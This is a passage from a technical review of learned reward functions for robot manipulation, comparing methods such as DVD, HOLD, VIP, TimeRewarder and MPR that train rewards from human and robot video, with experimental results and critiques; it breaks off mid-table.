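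The 67 per cent success rate on the drawer for the version without human clips is misleading. Chen and colleagues suspect that this version sends the arm to the same part of the table whatever the demonstration shows, which would explain why it almost never turned the tap. The tests are also lenient. The drawer, for example, counts as closed once the gap has shrunk from 0.07 to below 0.05 in the simulator's units, which is less than a third of the way to fully shut.

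At least one of the additional human categories that Chen and colleagues call unrelated to the targets is closely related to them. They list 15 categories, three of which are the targets, so the version with twelve additional categories must have included "Pulling something from left to right", which looks rather like turning a tap to the right. If they added categories in the order of their list, they added this one in the step from six to nine, when success on the tap rose from 17 to 53 per cent. Some of the apparent generalisation to new tasks may therefore come from training on a similar motion with a different label.

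The last test used a real WidowX200 arm. The reward trained on 80 robot clips each of closing a file cabinet and pushing something from left to right. The arm then worked in front of a toy kitchen, where it had to close the kitchen door, a familiar kind of task in a new scene, and push a tissue box from right to left, which was new in both respects. The number of successes in 20 trials was:

| Reward | Close door | Push box left |
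|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 5 | 5 |
| Concept2Robot's classifier | 4 | – |
| Robot clips only, human demonstration | 5 | 6 |
| Robot clips only, robot demonstration | 5 | 8 |
| Robot clips + 2 human categories | 7 | 7 |
| Robot clips + 6 human categories | 13 | 14 |
| Robot clips + 9 human categories | 9 | 11 |
| Robot clips + 12 human categories | 10 | 9 |

The best of the four versions succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, compared with 11 or 13 without human clips, but 20 trials per task is a small sample, and the other versions did less well. Averaged over all four, the success rate was 50 per cent with human clips, about 30 per cent without them and 25 per cent for random actions. This roughly agrees with the overall gain of 15 to 20 points that Chen and colleagues report. Preparing the video prediction model took about 75 hours of unattended robot movement, part of it in front of the toy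 kitchen, so the robot already had data from that scene.

### What the labels and the robot clips contribute

The comparison "with and without human video" understates how much DVD depends on human labels. The versions with only robot clips still used the frozen encoder, which had learned from SSv2's labels, including those for the target tasks. The gain of 15 to 20 points therefore measures only the benefit of reusing some SSv2 clips to train the comparison network. No experiment removed the labels from the encoder's training, so the results don't show how well DVD would work on unlabelled footage.

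When training the comparison network, a variety of tasks seems to matter more than extra examples of the robot's own tasks. On the real arm, adding human clips of the two tasks already in the robot data helped little, and the large improvement came after adding four more categories. A plausible reason is that a network can tell two or three tasks apart using crude cues, such as which part of the image moves, but these cues become less reliable with more categories. Adding categories helps only up to a point. Nine worked best in simulation and six on the real arm, and a user would probably have to find the right number by trial and error.

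Accuracy on recorded clips would be a poor guide to that choice. The version with only robot clips judged 99 per cent of its validation pairs correctly, and the version with twelve human categories judged 89 per cent correctly. Yet the robot-only version was worse at guiding the robot. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because pairs of human clips are harder to judge, but Mattson and colleagues found a similar mismatch with XIRL.

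Chen and colleagues cut the robot clips from 120 to 20 per task, and performance in new environments fell only slightly. They did not report results without any robot clips. Their main evidence that some robot video is necessary is that DVD beat Concept2Robot's classifier by about 20 points in the environment tests, where the classifier often led the arm to push the cup away whatever the instruction. But DVD also differs from the classifier in comparing a pair of videos rather than sorting a single video into 174 categories, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the robot clips.

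A later comparison makes their contribution look smaller. In *Adapt2Reward*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reran DVD and Concept2Robot in DVD's original scene, with a fourth target task and a different video prediction model. When trained without clips of the target tasks, DVD succeeded in 19 per cent of trials with robot clips alone, and in 28, 32 and 40 per cent when three, six and nine categories of human video were added. This supports the claim that human video helps. However, Concept2Robot reached 34 per cent with no robot clips, beating every version of DVD except the one with nine human categories, though it had the advantage of a classifier trained on the target categories. Human labels for the target tasks thus seem to have helped about as much as robot clips of other tasks plus six or more human categories.

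The need for robot clips may also depend on how much the network has learned beforehand. *RoboJev* (2026) fine-tunes a large vision-language model on robot episodes to detect success. On robots and laboratories outside the fine-tuning data, the model's AUROC, the probability that a successful episode scores above a failed one, was 0.890, compared with 0.900 without fine-tuning. Robot video gave no advantage there, though the starting model was far larger than DVD's encoder.

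### Telling failure from success

DVD learns to distinguish closing something from opening it, but not from nearly closing it, because its mismatched pairs come from different tasks and almost all its clips show successes. Yang and colleagues criticised DVD mainly for this and added failed robot attempts to the training data.

Adapt2Reward specifies the task with a sentence instead of a demonstration. It sorts each task's failed clips into three groups by visual similarity and learns a short code, called a failure prompt, for each group. Together, the failure prompt and the task sentence describe one way to fail. Training pulls each failed clip towards its own description and pushes successful clips away from all of these descriptions. A simpler version, which only learned to label each robot clip as a success or a failure, gave high rewards to failed attempts at new tasks.

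In the test on new tasks, Adapt2Reward succeeded in 69 per cent of trials with six human categories, compared with DVD's 32 per cent. The failed clips explain only part of that gap, because Adapt2Reward also started from a network trained on 17 million human images and videos with captions, and it used 560 robot clips per task. But removing the failed clips lowered Adapt2Reward's success rate substantially, and a mixture of random attempts and near misses worked better than either kind alone. Near misses are hard to collect because the robot must first be fairly good at the task.

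### Where the idea went

By late 2026, few new systems trained a reward exactly as DVD did, but its way of using labels had spread. Some reward models now take a sentence instead of a category or demonstration. *RoboReward* (2026) creates negative examples by pairing successful robot clips with the wrong task description, much as DVD pairs clips of different tasks. *Robometer* (2026) includes a test of whether a reward model scores the correct task above the others.

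Other researchers also used labelled human video, but not as a reward. *Learning Video-Conditioned Policies for Unseen Manipulation Tasks* (2023), which names DVD as the closest earlier work, uses a network trained on human action recognition to identify the task in a video for a robot's policy. *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also first trains a network to classify human actions, then adapts it with robot demonstrations to guide a policy.

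Same-task pairs are also still used, now without the robot clips. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict a person's movements and future video frames from another person's demonstration of a similar task. A list of task types narrows the candidates, and software then picks the clips whose motions match best. To see what robot pairs would add, the researchers trained one version on 1,000 hours of human pairs and another on 1,000 hours of robot pairs. After a simple alignment, software could match the two networks' internal descriptions of the same robot clip 60 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the original video model. Variety among people may therefore supply part of what DVD gained from its robot clips, although this method needs recorded hand movements and a later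 round of training on robot data.

Alakuijala and colleagues tested HOLD on DVD's drawer, cup and tap tasks. HOLD uses neither task labels nor robot clips to train its reward.

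## Learning from elapsed time alone

People in videos usually have a goal and get closer to it as the clip runs. Someone closing a drawer, for example, walks up, reaches out and pushes. The order of the frames shows the direction of progress, and the time between them shows how much of the task remains. Neither signal requires annotation. If this is right, task labels add little, since a photograph of the closed drawer shows what the user wants more exactly than the label "Closing something" does.

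When no labels are needed, every clip can also contribute to every task. XIRL needs a new set of videos for each task, and DVD can train only on clips that someone has sorted into categories. A network that estimates the time between two frames can train on drawers, teapots and shoelaces together, and some of what it learns applies to all of them. For example, anyone pushing a cup to the right has to approach it from the left first. Alakuijala and colleagues give two reasons to expect such knowledge to carry over to robots. Objects obey the same physical laws whoever moves them, and if the hands, rooms, objects and camera angles in the footage vary enough, the network may handle a robot arm as one more variation.

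### Time remaining as a reward

Their method, Human Offline Learned Distances (HOLD), is built on the time-to-goal distance $\delta(s,g)$. This is the average number of time steps that an expert needs to get from state $s$ to the state shown in a goal image $g$:

$$\delta(s,g)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,T \mid s_0=s,\; s_T=g\,\right]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $T$ is the step at which it reaches the goal. If the reward is −1 per step until then, the expert's value function is exactly $-\delta$. For example, when a person is 24 frames away from closing a drawer, the value is −24. Footage of someone taking the shortest route therefore records the value function, even though it contains no actions.

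A robot arm may need 72 steps from the same position, so a network trained on people will get the number wrong. Alakuijala and colleagues argue that it only has to get the ranking right. If $d$ is the learned estimate and $\delta$ the robot's own shortest time, then for all states $s$ and $s'$ and every goal $g$:

$$\delta(s,g)>\delta(s',g)\;\Rightarrow\; d(s,g)>d(s',g)$$

States with equal $\delta$ must also have equal $d$. To see why the right order is enough, suppose that each action has a predictable result and that the arm starts 72 steps from the goal. It can be at best 71 steps away after one step and 70 after two, and the shortest route matches this minimum at every step. If $d$ orders states by their number of steps from the goal, the shortest route also has the lowest possible $d$ at every step, so a reward that penalises $d$ is highest on that route. This holds whether $d$ starts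 at 72 or at 7, but the order must be right for the robot, since a state in which a hand has nearly finished the task may be a dead end for a gripper.

### Counting frames or comparing them

HOLD has two versions. The regression version, HOLD-R, learns to count the frames between two images. If $s^i_t$ is frame $t$ of video $i$ and $T_i$ is the video's length, training minimises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\sum_{k=1}^{T_i-t}\left(d_\theta(s^i_t,\,s^i_{t+k})-k\right)^2$$

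Any later frame can serve as the goal, so a clip of 45 frames, the average in SSv2, supplies 990 training pairs.

Exact times are hard to predict because people work at different speeds. The time-contrastive version, HOLD-C, avoids predicting them by using the single-camera form of TCN's training, in which a frame's embedding has to be closer to the embedding of a frame within 0.2 seconds than to one more than 0.4 seconds away. The straight-line distance between two embeddings then serves as $d$. This distance is the same in both directions, so it can't represent the fact that knocking a cup off a table is much quicker than putting it back. HOLD-R can, because it treats the current image and the goal image separately.

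Both versions use the same reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},g)=-\frac{\max\left(0,\;d(s_{t+1},g)-d(g,g)\right)}{c}$$

The term $d(g,g)$ is the predicted distance from the goal image to itself. It should be zero, but HOLD-R may predict a few frames because some people in the clips idle after finishing. The constant $c$ scales the learned reward so that it doesn't outweigh the sparse reward of 1 that the robot also receives for success in most experiments. With $c=45$, a predicted distance of 18 frames and a baseline $d(g,g)$ of 3 give a reward of −0.33. HOLD in effect uses an estimate of a person's value function as the robot's reward, which can mislead a robot whose dynamics differ from the person's.

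### Faster learning, and an arm without a puck

Alakuijala and colleagues tested HOLD only on simulated arms, using pushing and drawer-opening tasks from RLV and three easier tasks from DVD. On pushing, the robot needed 80,000 steps to reach a given return with HOLD-C and the sparse reward combined, and 800,000 with the sparse reward alone. On drawer opening, it needed 150,000 steps with the combined reward. With the sparse reward alone, it had not reached the same return after 2.75 million steps, more than 18 times as many.

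With a single goal image, the policy learned to match the arm's position in the picture but did not learn to open the drawer. The researchers then split the task in two by adding an intermediate goal image, and the robot switched to the final image once the predicted distance had stayed below 1 for three steps. The additional image may explain some of the advantage over the sparse reward. It cannot explain all of it, because a policy trained with a crude reward based on pixel differences from the goal image did not reliably learn the task.

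The same weakness was clearer in pushing. Without the sparse reward, the arm soon matched its position in the goal image, regardless of where the puck was. Alakuijala and colleagues attribute this to the hand moving in nearly every frame of video, which makes its position an excellent predictor of elapsed time, while the object may sit still for most of the clip. The distance can therefore be fairly accurate on human footage and still contain little information about the object. For tasks in which the object's position varies, they suggest using HOLD to guide exploration alongside a sparse reward.

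The learned reward was sometimes enough by itself. With the intermediate goal image, HOLD-R alone did about as well on drawer opening as the sparse reward alone. On DVD's drawer-closing task, the robot succeeded after 22,000 steps without any success signal. The DVD tasks are otherwise a weak test of HOLD, because the robot learned them almost as fast from the sparse reward as from a hand-written reward that used the true positions of the arm and objects.

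Learning was also faster with HOLD-C than with a reward built from R3M, which Nair and colleagues designed to supply image features for imitation learning. R3M is trained to place frames close together in its embedding space if they are close in time, and further apart if they are distant in time or from different videos. A second network scores how well the change between two frames fits the sentence describing the clip. To turn R3M into a reward, Alakuijala and colleagues measured the distance between the embeddings of the current image and the goal image. HOLD-C's training set, SSv2, contains about 7.6 million frames, while R3M trained on a subset of Ego4D with about 4.3 million, according to Ma and colleagues, who used the same subset. Alakuijala and colleagues stress that HOLD-C did better with less data, but they compare the 200 hours of SSv2 with 3,500 hours of Ego4D. HOLD's real advantage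 is that its training needed no sentences describing the clips.

As with XIRL and DVD, good scores on recorded video did not mean a good reward. Alakuijala and colleagues had hoped to select networks by how well they ordered the frames of unseen human clips. The HOLD-R network that worked best on the robot had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the true order, while two networks that did slightly worse on the robot had 0.71. For HOLD-C, a network with a correlation of 0.62 trained the robot better than one with 0.66, although the second may have needed longer training.

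### The task information that remains

HOLD needs no labels, but people still supply task information in other ways, such as by trimming the SSv2 clips. No experiment with HOLD used long, uncut recordings.

The goal image provides more information, since it comes from the robot's own camera and shows both the objects and the arm in their final positions. For drawer opening, somebody also had to notice that the task has two stages and arrange the scene for each. The sparse reward adds further information. A simulator can calculate it from the object's position, but on a real robot someone has to build a success detector or watch the attempts. For pushing, it was the only part of the reward that encouraged the robot to move the puck.

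The main HOLD-R network also used labels, because it learned to classify SSv2's 174 categories before it learned to estimate time. This pretraining seems not to have been essential, since smaller HOLD-R networks without it led to only slightly slower learning on the robot. HOLD-C, which produced the tenfold and eighteenfold speedups, used no task labels.

### A distance that falls steadily

Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP), the method of Ma and colleagues, also learns a distance to a goal image from unlabelled video, but derives it from reinforcement learning. It starts with the problem of finding the behaviour that reaches the goal soonest while staying close to what people do in the videos. Solving this directly would require the actions of the person in the video, so Ma and colleagues solve its mathematical dual, an equivalent problem in which only a value function has to be found. If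 each action has a predictable result, the dual can be solved without knowing the actions.

They define the value of frame $o$ as $-D(o)$, where $D(o)=\|\phi(o)-\phi(g)\|$ is the distance between the embeddings of the frame and the goal. For a stretch of video that starts at $o_0$ and ends at $g$, the training loss is

$$(1-\gamma)\,D(o_0)+\log\,\underset{k}{\operatorname{mean}}\;\exp\left(1+\gamma D(o_{k+1})-D(o_k)\right)$$

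with $\gamma=0.98$. This is the form in VIP's code. The printed equation has different signs, a discrepancy that Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *TimeRewarder*, which presents a later method.

The left-hand term pulls the first frame towards the goal. The right-hand term is large when the distance fails to fall from one frame to the next. For a drawer that closes in four steps, with the discount ignored, the right-hand term is 0 if the distances are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. It rises to about 0.72 if they are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0, even though both sequences start and end at the same values. Training therefore favours a distance that falls steadily, which gives a robot a direction to follow even when it is far from the goal.

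HOLD-R learns each time interval separately by counting frames, whereas VIP compares only neighbouring frames and builds longer distances from those comparisons. Unlike VIP, HOLD-C separates distant frames regardless of how far apart they are in time. In a small test on robot recordings of a sliding door, Ma and colleagues found that standard time-contrastive training, which HOLD-C also uses, left many local minima, points where any small movement increases the distance, while VIP's distance fell smoothly. A limitation of both VIP and HOLD-C is that the distance is the same in both directions.

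Liu and colleagues found a flaw in VIP's loss. In a simple chain of states, scaling up all the distances together can lower the loss without limit, so training has no definite solution. But scaling preserves the ranking of states, which may explain why VIP often works anyway.

VIP's reward is the reduction in distance at each step, $D(o_t)-D(o_{t+1})$. This looks quite different from HOLD's penalty on the remaining distance, but the two are closely related:

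$$D(o_t)-D(o_{t+1})=-(1-\gamma)D(o_{t+1})+\left[D(o_t)-\gamma D(o_{t+1})\right]$$

The bracketed term is potential shaping, which adds the change in some function of the state and leaves the best policy unchanged. The remaining term is a scaled-down version of HOLD's penalty, so with the same distance, the two rewards have the same best policy in principle. In practice, Alakuijala and colleagues found that rewarding the change in distance worked consistently worse for HOLD, possibly because small errors in the distance have more influence on the change from step to step.

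### VIP without a success signal

Ma and colleagues tested VIP on 12 tasks in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen, with each task seen from three camera positions. The robot learned by trial and error from VIP's reward alone and succeeded 40 per cent of the time. When it used VIP's image features with a sparse reward instead, it solved none of the tasks. This is stronger evidence than HOLD's that a reward from human video can specify a task, because the only other information was a goal image.

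The goal image was the last frame of a successful robot demonstration, so it showed a feasible final position for the arm. Matching the arm's position could be enough for some tasks, as it nearly was for HOLD. But when Ma and colleagues planned with VIP's reward, both the arm and the objects generally moved towards their goal positions. For 8 of the 12 tasks, VIP's reward from at least one camera position also correlated strongly with a hand-written reward.

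VIP's advantage seems to come from more than better image features. In imitation learning, which uses the features but not the reward, R3M succeeded in 56 per cent of trials and VIP in 54 per cent. Other networks trained on Ego4D, but without a time-based objective, produced poor rewards, so how VIP learns from time appears to matter more than the footage it learns from.

In the real-robot experiments that weighted recorded steps by reward, the numbers of successes in ten trials were:

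| Task | VIP | R3M | VIP trained only on the robot's recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Push bottle | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Place toy melon on plate | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold towel | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column is the clearest evidence that human video helped. VIP trained on only the robot's 20 to 30 recordings per task learned features so poor that safety checks almost always stopped the arm. But the table does not isolate the reward's effect, because each policy also used its network's image features. VIP beat R3M on three of the four tasks even when both policies copied every step equally. The reward still helped, raising VIP's successes at towel folding from two to nine.

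### Progress as a fraction of the clip

TimeRewarder, the method of Liu and colleagues, does without a goal image. It learns the signed distance in time between any two frames of a video, as a fraction of the video's length. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames,

$$d_{uv}=\frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

In a clip of five frames, going from the second to the third counts as 0.25, and the reverse counts as −0.25. The steps in a demonstration add up to 1 whether it is slow or fast. The robot's reward for each step is the predicted distance from the image before the step to the image after it, plus a sparse reward for success.

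The reversed pairs stand in for failures, which the training videos do not contain. A ball slipping out of a gripper looks somewhat like a successful grasp played backwards, so it should earn a negative reward. When Liu and colleagues left out the reversed pairs, performance fell sharply on putting a ball in a basket and on pushing a kettle with a stick. Training also uses neighbouring frames more often than distant ones, because the robot's reward always compares neighbouring images.

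TimeRewarder needs no goal image because it trains a separate network for each task. If every video shows a drawer opening, then "forwards" can only mean towards an open drawer. The method therefore depends on demonstrations of the same task, as XIRL does, but it uses time instead of matching frames. The description "learning from elapsed time alone" fits it less well than it fits HOLD or VIP.

In the main experiments, each network trained on 100 videos of a scripted robot doing one of ten simulated manipulation tasks from Meta-World. The robot then practised for 200,000 steps with the learned reward and the success signal. TimeRewarder gave the highest success rate and the fastest learning on nine of the ten tasks. It beat VIP and *PROGRESSOR* (2024), a method that predicts where a frame lies between a starting image and a goal image. It also beat Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine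 tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the hand-written reward giving little guidance before the gripper touches anything.

These comparisons do not settle whether TimeRewarder would make better use of human video than VIP, because the VIP baseline was trained on robot videos of the task instead of Ego4D. The results may also depend heavily on the success signal. Liu and colleagues also ran the methods without this signal and report no successes within 200,000 steps, but it is unclear whether this refers to every method or only to one extra baseline.

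Liu and colleagues tested human video in a smaller experiment on three tasks, filming 20 clips of people per task from a fixed camera position and 20 from varying positions. A reward trained on either set of human clips alone gave low success rates, as did one trained on a single robot video. Combining human clips with the single robot video gave substantially higher success rates. With 100 robot videos, adding the human clips made learning slightly faster but left final performance about the same. Human video therefore helped most when robot video was scarce, but could not completely replace it.

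### New environments, bodies and tasks

The three methods face different tests, because they differ in what they have seen before the robot starts to practise:

| | HOLD | VIP | TimeRewarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human footage | SSv2, many tasks | Ego4D, many tasks | 20 clips of the robot's task |
| Robot footage | None | None | 1 or 100 videos of the task |
| What specifies the task | Goal image, usually a success signal | Goal image | Training videos, success signal |
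| Real-robot test | No | Yes, learning from recordings | No |

VIP provides the best evidence of generalisation to new environments. A single network, trained on video of homes and workplaces and then frozen, gave useful rewards in a simulated kitchen and on a real tabletop. HOLD also transferred to new environments, but only simulated ones. TimeRewarder's main tests vary the starting positions of the robot and objects within one simulator, which is a much smaller change.

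A later experiment suggests that footage of people is often not enough in a new environment. In *ViVa*, Dashora, Ghosh and Levine (2025) trained a time-to-goal value function on Ego4D and added its output to a sparse reward. Training on human video helped considerably when there was little robot data, but the value function also had to train on footage from the robot's own simulator, which could show other tasks or failed attempts. They conclude that human video "is not sufficient to solve online RL alone". This is compatible with VIP's 40 per cent, because the tasks, starting positions and learning algorithms were different.

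HOLD and VIP succeeded without training on robot footage, which shows that some of what predicts time in human video also applies to a robot arm. HOLD's failure with the puck shows that the position of the arm, which is the easiest part to transfer, may not be the part that defines the task. TimeRewarder's reward did poorly when trained without footage of the robot, but it was trained on only 20 human clips, compared with about 169,000 for HOLD and 72,000 for VIP.

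HOLD and VIP can take on a new task given a goal image, whereas TimeRewarder has to train a new network. HOLD's pushing task, in which the robot pushes a puck towards the camera, is probably new in a fairly strong sense. Alakuijala and colleagues found only three SSv2 clips of someone moving a cap towards the camera. In one, a person drags a baseball cap, and in the other two, someone holds a bottle cap up to the lens. However, this is also the task on which HOLD needed the success signal to take account of the puck.

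A goal image cannot specify every task either. Ma and colleagues note that it cannot express instructions about intermediate steps. For example, "wipe the table three times" may end in the same picture as "wipe the table once". They tested VIP only with goal images from the robot's own setting. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that visual goals can be sensitive to changes in camera angle, body and layout.

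More recent systems keep the timestamps but specify the task in words. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes its training videos as unlabelled, yet pairs every frame with a description of the task. In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used more than 7,000 hours of video to train a model to predict how many seconds remain until an instruction is complete. About a fifth of the recordings show people. Each segment needs an instruction and a completion time, which is usually the end of the segment.

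Huang and colleagues' model receives eight frames at once. If these were evenly spaced and in order, it could estimate the time from a frame's position alone, so they picked frames at irregular intervals and shuffled them during training. When they used the model's predictions to shape the reward for real robots learning by trial and error, the success rate was 72.5 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent for the strongest alternative. Most of the recordings show robots, so the result is stronger evidence for time as a training signal than for human video as the source.

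## Learning by predicting what happens next

A time-to-goal reward has to estimate from a single image how long the rest of the task will take. When a hand reaches for an open drawer to close it, the number of frames left depends on how fast the person works and whether they are interrupted. The next fraction of a second is much easier to predict, because the hand will touch the drawer front and then push it in. Some researchers therefore reward a robot when the next moment looks like what a competent person would make happen, and leave long-term planning to reinforcement learning.

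Verghese and Atkeson make the main case for this view. If a person hesitates, a time-to-goal label is wrong for every earlier frame, but a label for the next moment is wrong only during the hesitation. They also argue that people and robots have different dynamics. HOLD and VIP score a robot with something like a person's value function. With a reward for single steps, the reinforcement learning algorithm learns the value function from the robot's own attempts, so it reflects what that robot can do.

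They compare this to DAgger, an imitation method in which an expert says what to do in the states the learner has reached. The comparison is loose because a real expert can give sensible advice after a robot has knocked a cup over, while the successful human clips used to train the network probably include few such states.

### Scoring the whole picture

The simplest way to build such a reward is to train a network to predict video and then ask how well it predicts the robot's. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call their version VIPER. If $x_t$ is the frame at time $t$, the reward is

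$$r_t=\ln p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})+\beta\,r^{\text{expl}}_t$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the video model gives to the frame that actually came next. A frame with probability 0.5 earns −0.69 from the first term, and a frame with probability 0.01 earns −4.61. The second term is a bonus for exploring.

The bonus is included because the most probable video may not look like a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, even though that sequence is extremely unlikely to occur. A robot that only maximises probability has a similar incentive to behave monotonously. On one set of robot tasks, the arm in the training videos barely moved between neighbouring frames, so the model gave high probability to staying still and the trained policies rarely touched anything. Using only every fourth frame reduced the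 problem.

Agents trained with VIPER's reward came close to expert performance on 15 simulated control tasks, and on six robot manipulation tasks they beat agents trained with the simulator's own sparse reward. But VIPER's training videos showed no people. They were recorded in the same simulators and games as the tests, using programs that had trained on the true reward or planned with full knowledge of the simulator's state. Someone therefore had to solve each task before VIPER could learn a reward for it. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that such expert video is not readily available in the real world.

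One experiment tested a new combination of robot and task. The model was trained on video of a Sawyer arm doing 23 tasks and a Franka arm doing 30, with 20 tasks in common. The Franka then learned a saucepan task using the model's reward, although the model had been given no video of the Franka doing it. Both robots were in the training data, so this is a smaller step than transfer from a human hand to a gripper.

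A model of the whole picture also learns details irrelevant to the task. In the expert videos of the game Pong, the opponent's score was always zero. Once the opponent scored against a learning agent, the screen no longer resembled the training data and the agent tended to behave erratically, though covering the scoreboard helped.

*Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the probability of the next frame with a reward based on the model's uncertainty about it. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, predicts the next frame from the previous two. If the situation resembles expert behaviour, the model's possible predictions are similar and the robot earns a high reward. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictions vary more and the reward is lower. This rewards the robot for reaching a situation with a predictable continuation, whether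 or not that continuation follows. Escontrela and colleagues had listed a preference for low-uncertainty states as a possible weakness of VIPER. *Diffusion Reward* rewards those states directly, but balances this with an exploration bonus and a sparse reward for success.

Diffusion Reward outperformed the best competing method by 38 per cent on seven gripper tasks from Meta-World and by 35 per cent on three tasks with a simulated hand. It also sped up learning on five Meta-World tasks missing from its training videos. Its videos again came from scripts and trained policies in the test simulators, apart from some recordings of real robots, so neither method's results are evidence about learning from human video.

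### Predicting how the object moves

Verghese and Atkeson do train on people. Their method, Motion Prediction Reward (MPR), predicts the movement of points on the object instead of the whole next frame. For a task such as opening a microwave, training has four steps:

1. A program retrieves clips with a matching label from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS, another collection of first-person kitchen video.
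2. Existing vision networks find the microwave, outline it in every frame, and follow a grid of 32 by 32 points through the clip.
3. The program subtracts the average motion of the background from the motion of the microwave's points, because the camera is on a moving head.
4. A network learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame. It receives the current and previous images, the current positions of the points, and the fraction of the clip that has passed.

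When the robot attempts the task, the same software tracks points on the robot's microwave. Let $\Delta\hat p_i$ be the predicted movement of point $i$ and $\Delta p_i$ its observed movement. The reward for a step with $n$ points on the object is

$$r_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\frac{\Delta\hat p_i\cdot\Delta p_i}{\|\Delta\hat p_i\|\,\|\Delta p_i\|}\right)-1$$

The published formula is a sum, but the stated range of 0 to 1 before the subtraction implies an average. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. A point that moves in the predicted direction contributes 1, a point 60 degrees off contributes 0.5, and a point that moves the wrong way contributes 0. If the gripper misses the handle, the door stays still and the step's score is the minimum, −1. The size of the movement doesn't affect the score, so a slow robot arm can score as well as a fast human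 hand.

Verghese and Atkeson added the −1 because, in an early version with positive rewards, the robot kept moving the object about to collect more reward instead of finishing the task, which would have ended the episode. With the −1, the reward is negative at nearly every step, so the robot does better by finishing. But the end of the episode then becomes a signal of success, which something other than the human video has to detect.

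A base policy first learns to imitate 10 demonstrations in which a person steers the real robot, or 20 demonstrations in simulation. That policy then stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains a second policy that makes small corrections to the base policy's actions. Taking half of each training batch from the demonstrations, scored with the learned reward, discourages the robot from straying far from them.

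In the simulated kitchen, they compared MPR with VIP, a sparse reward, and a hand-written reward that used the true positions of objects. MPR, VIP and the hand-written reward performed about equally at opening a cabinet. At opening a microwave, MPR clearly beat VIP and roughly matched the hand-written reward. VIP's scores on the microwave task were misleading in certain states, even during successful demonstrations. The plots show the best policy found so far, which hides any later decline.

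On a real Franka arm, each run had 100 practice attempts, taking between an hour and an hour and a half. The success rates, in per cent, are averages over three runs with 20 trials each, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Task | Base policy | With MPR | With VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45 | 76.7 ± 20.8 | 23.3 ± 32.1 |
| Fold cloth | 45 | 73.3 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 14.4 |
| Wipe counter | 40 | 56.7 ± 12.6 | 21.7 ± 10.4 |

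Practising with VIP's reward made the robot worse on average at all three tasks. In one failed attempt at the microwave, the gripper missed the handle but pulled back anyway, and VIP still gave some reward for the motion. In one cloth-folding run, the robot learned to skip the grasp and move its gripper straight to the gripper's position in the goal image. The arm trained with HOLD had done much the same when it ignored the puck.

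These failures are good evidence that a reward should be based on the object, but weaker evidence that it should be based on predicting only one step ahead, because the comparison changes several things at once. VIP is a single network for all tasks, while MPR trained a separate network on clips of each target task and used masks that picked out the object. Nobody trained a time-to-goal network on the same clips with the same masks. When Verghese and Atkeson removed the masks from MPR, its reward became noisier and the robot learned more slowly, so some of the advantage seems to come from the masks. None of the real-robot experiments used only a success signal, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement over the base policy required human video.

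### Free of the body, tied to the task

MPR requires less correspondence between person and robot than most earlier methods. It needs no matching of hand to gripper, and no robot video to train the reward. The reward does not depend on the hand or the gripper, as long as the object's outline excludes them. As with XIRL, a new arm needs no new reward, though it needs new demonstrations for the base policy.

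However, this method needs videos grouped by task, which HOLD and VIP did not, and someone must choose the relevant objects for the detector to look for. Each task also needs its own network of 560 million parameters, which takes 12 to 48 hours to train on two graphics cards. Verghese and Atkeson had some success retrieving clips by their visual content instead of their labels. This might extend the method to unlabelled collections, but someone would still have to name the task.

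The network still relies partly on elapsed time, using the fraction of the clip that has passed to identify the stage of the task. A long pause shifts that fraction for the other frames too, so the damage may extend beyond the pause itself. It should still be milder than in HOLD, because time is only one of several inputs here, whereas HOLD has to predict it.

### Learning what to ignore

Object masks are a crude way to remove distractions, because a person has to name the objects. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiTaR, which tries to learn what to ignore. Its training clips come with instructions such as "push the red T-shaped block into place", which it uses to separate the task-relevant content of each clip from the rest.

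First, a network learns to reconstruct the later part of a five-frame clip from the earlier part, the instruction and a short code. The instruction already describes the task, so the code is most useful for recording everything else, such as the lighting and the camera angle. The researchers then freeze this network and remove the instruction from the input to the part that does the reconstruction. A second code has to supply the missing information, which should be the change that matters for the task. The two codes may not separate the information cleanly. An instruction to push a block doesn't specify how far the block moves in five frames, so the first code may record that too.

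Another network learns to predict the task-relevant code from the preceding frames and the instruction. If its error at time $t$ is $e_t$, the reward is

$$r_t=e^{-e_t}-e^{-e_{t-4}}$$

The robot receives a reward of about 0.21 when the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over four steps. It is rewarded for behaving more like the training videos than it did moments earlier, and receives about zero if the similarity stays constant. Apart from discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the difference between its last few scores and its first few, so this is close to potential shaping. Li and colleagues keep the simulator's sparse reward, which is still needed to define the task.

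All methods in their simulated tests shared the same learning algorithm, success signal and exploration bonus. ReWiND, the strongest earlier method on Meta-World, estimates progress from video and an instruction. The final success rates, in per cent, were:

| Reward | Meta-World, 12 tasks | ManiSkill, 4 tasks | Real robot, 3 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned reward | 56.8 | 74.6 | – |
| VIPER | 39.9 | 40.9 | 16.7 |
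| Diffusion Reward | 13.1 | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| ReWiND | 65.2 | 55.0 | 43.3 |
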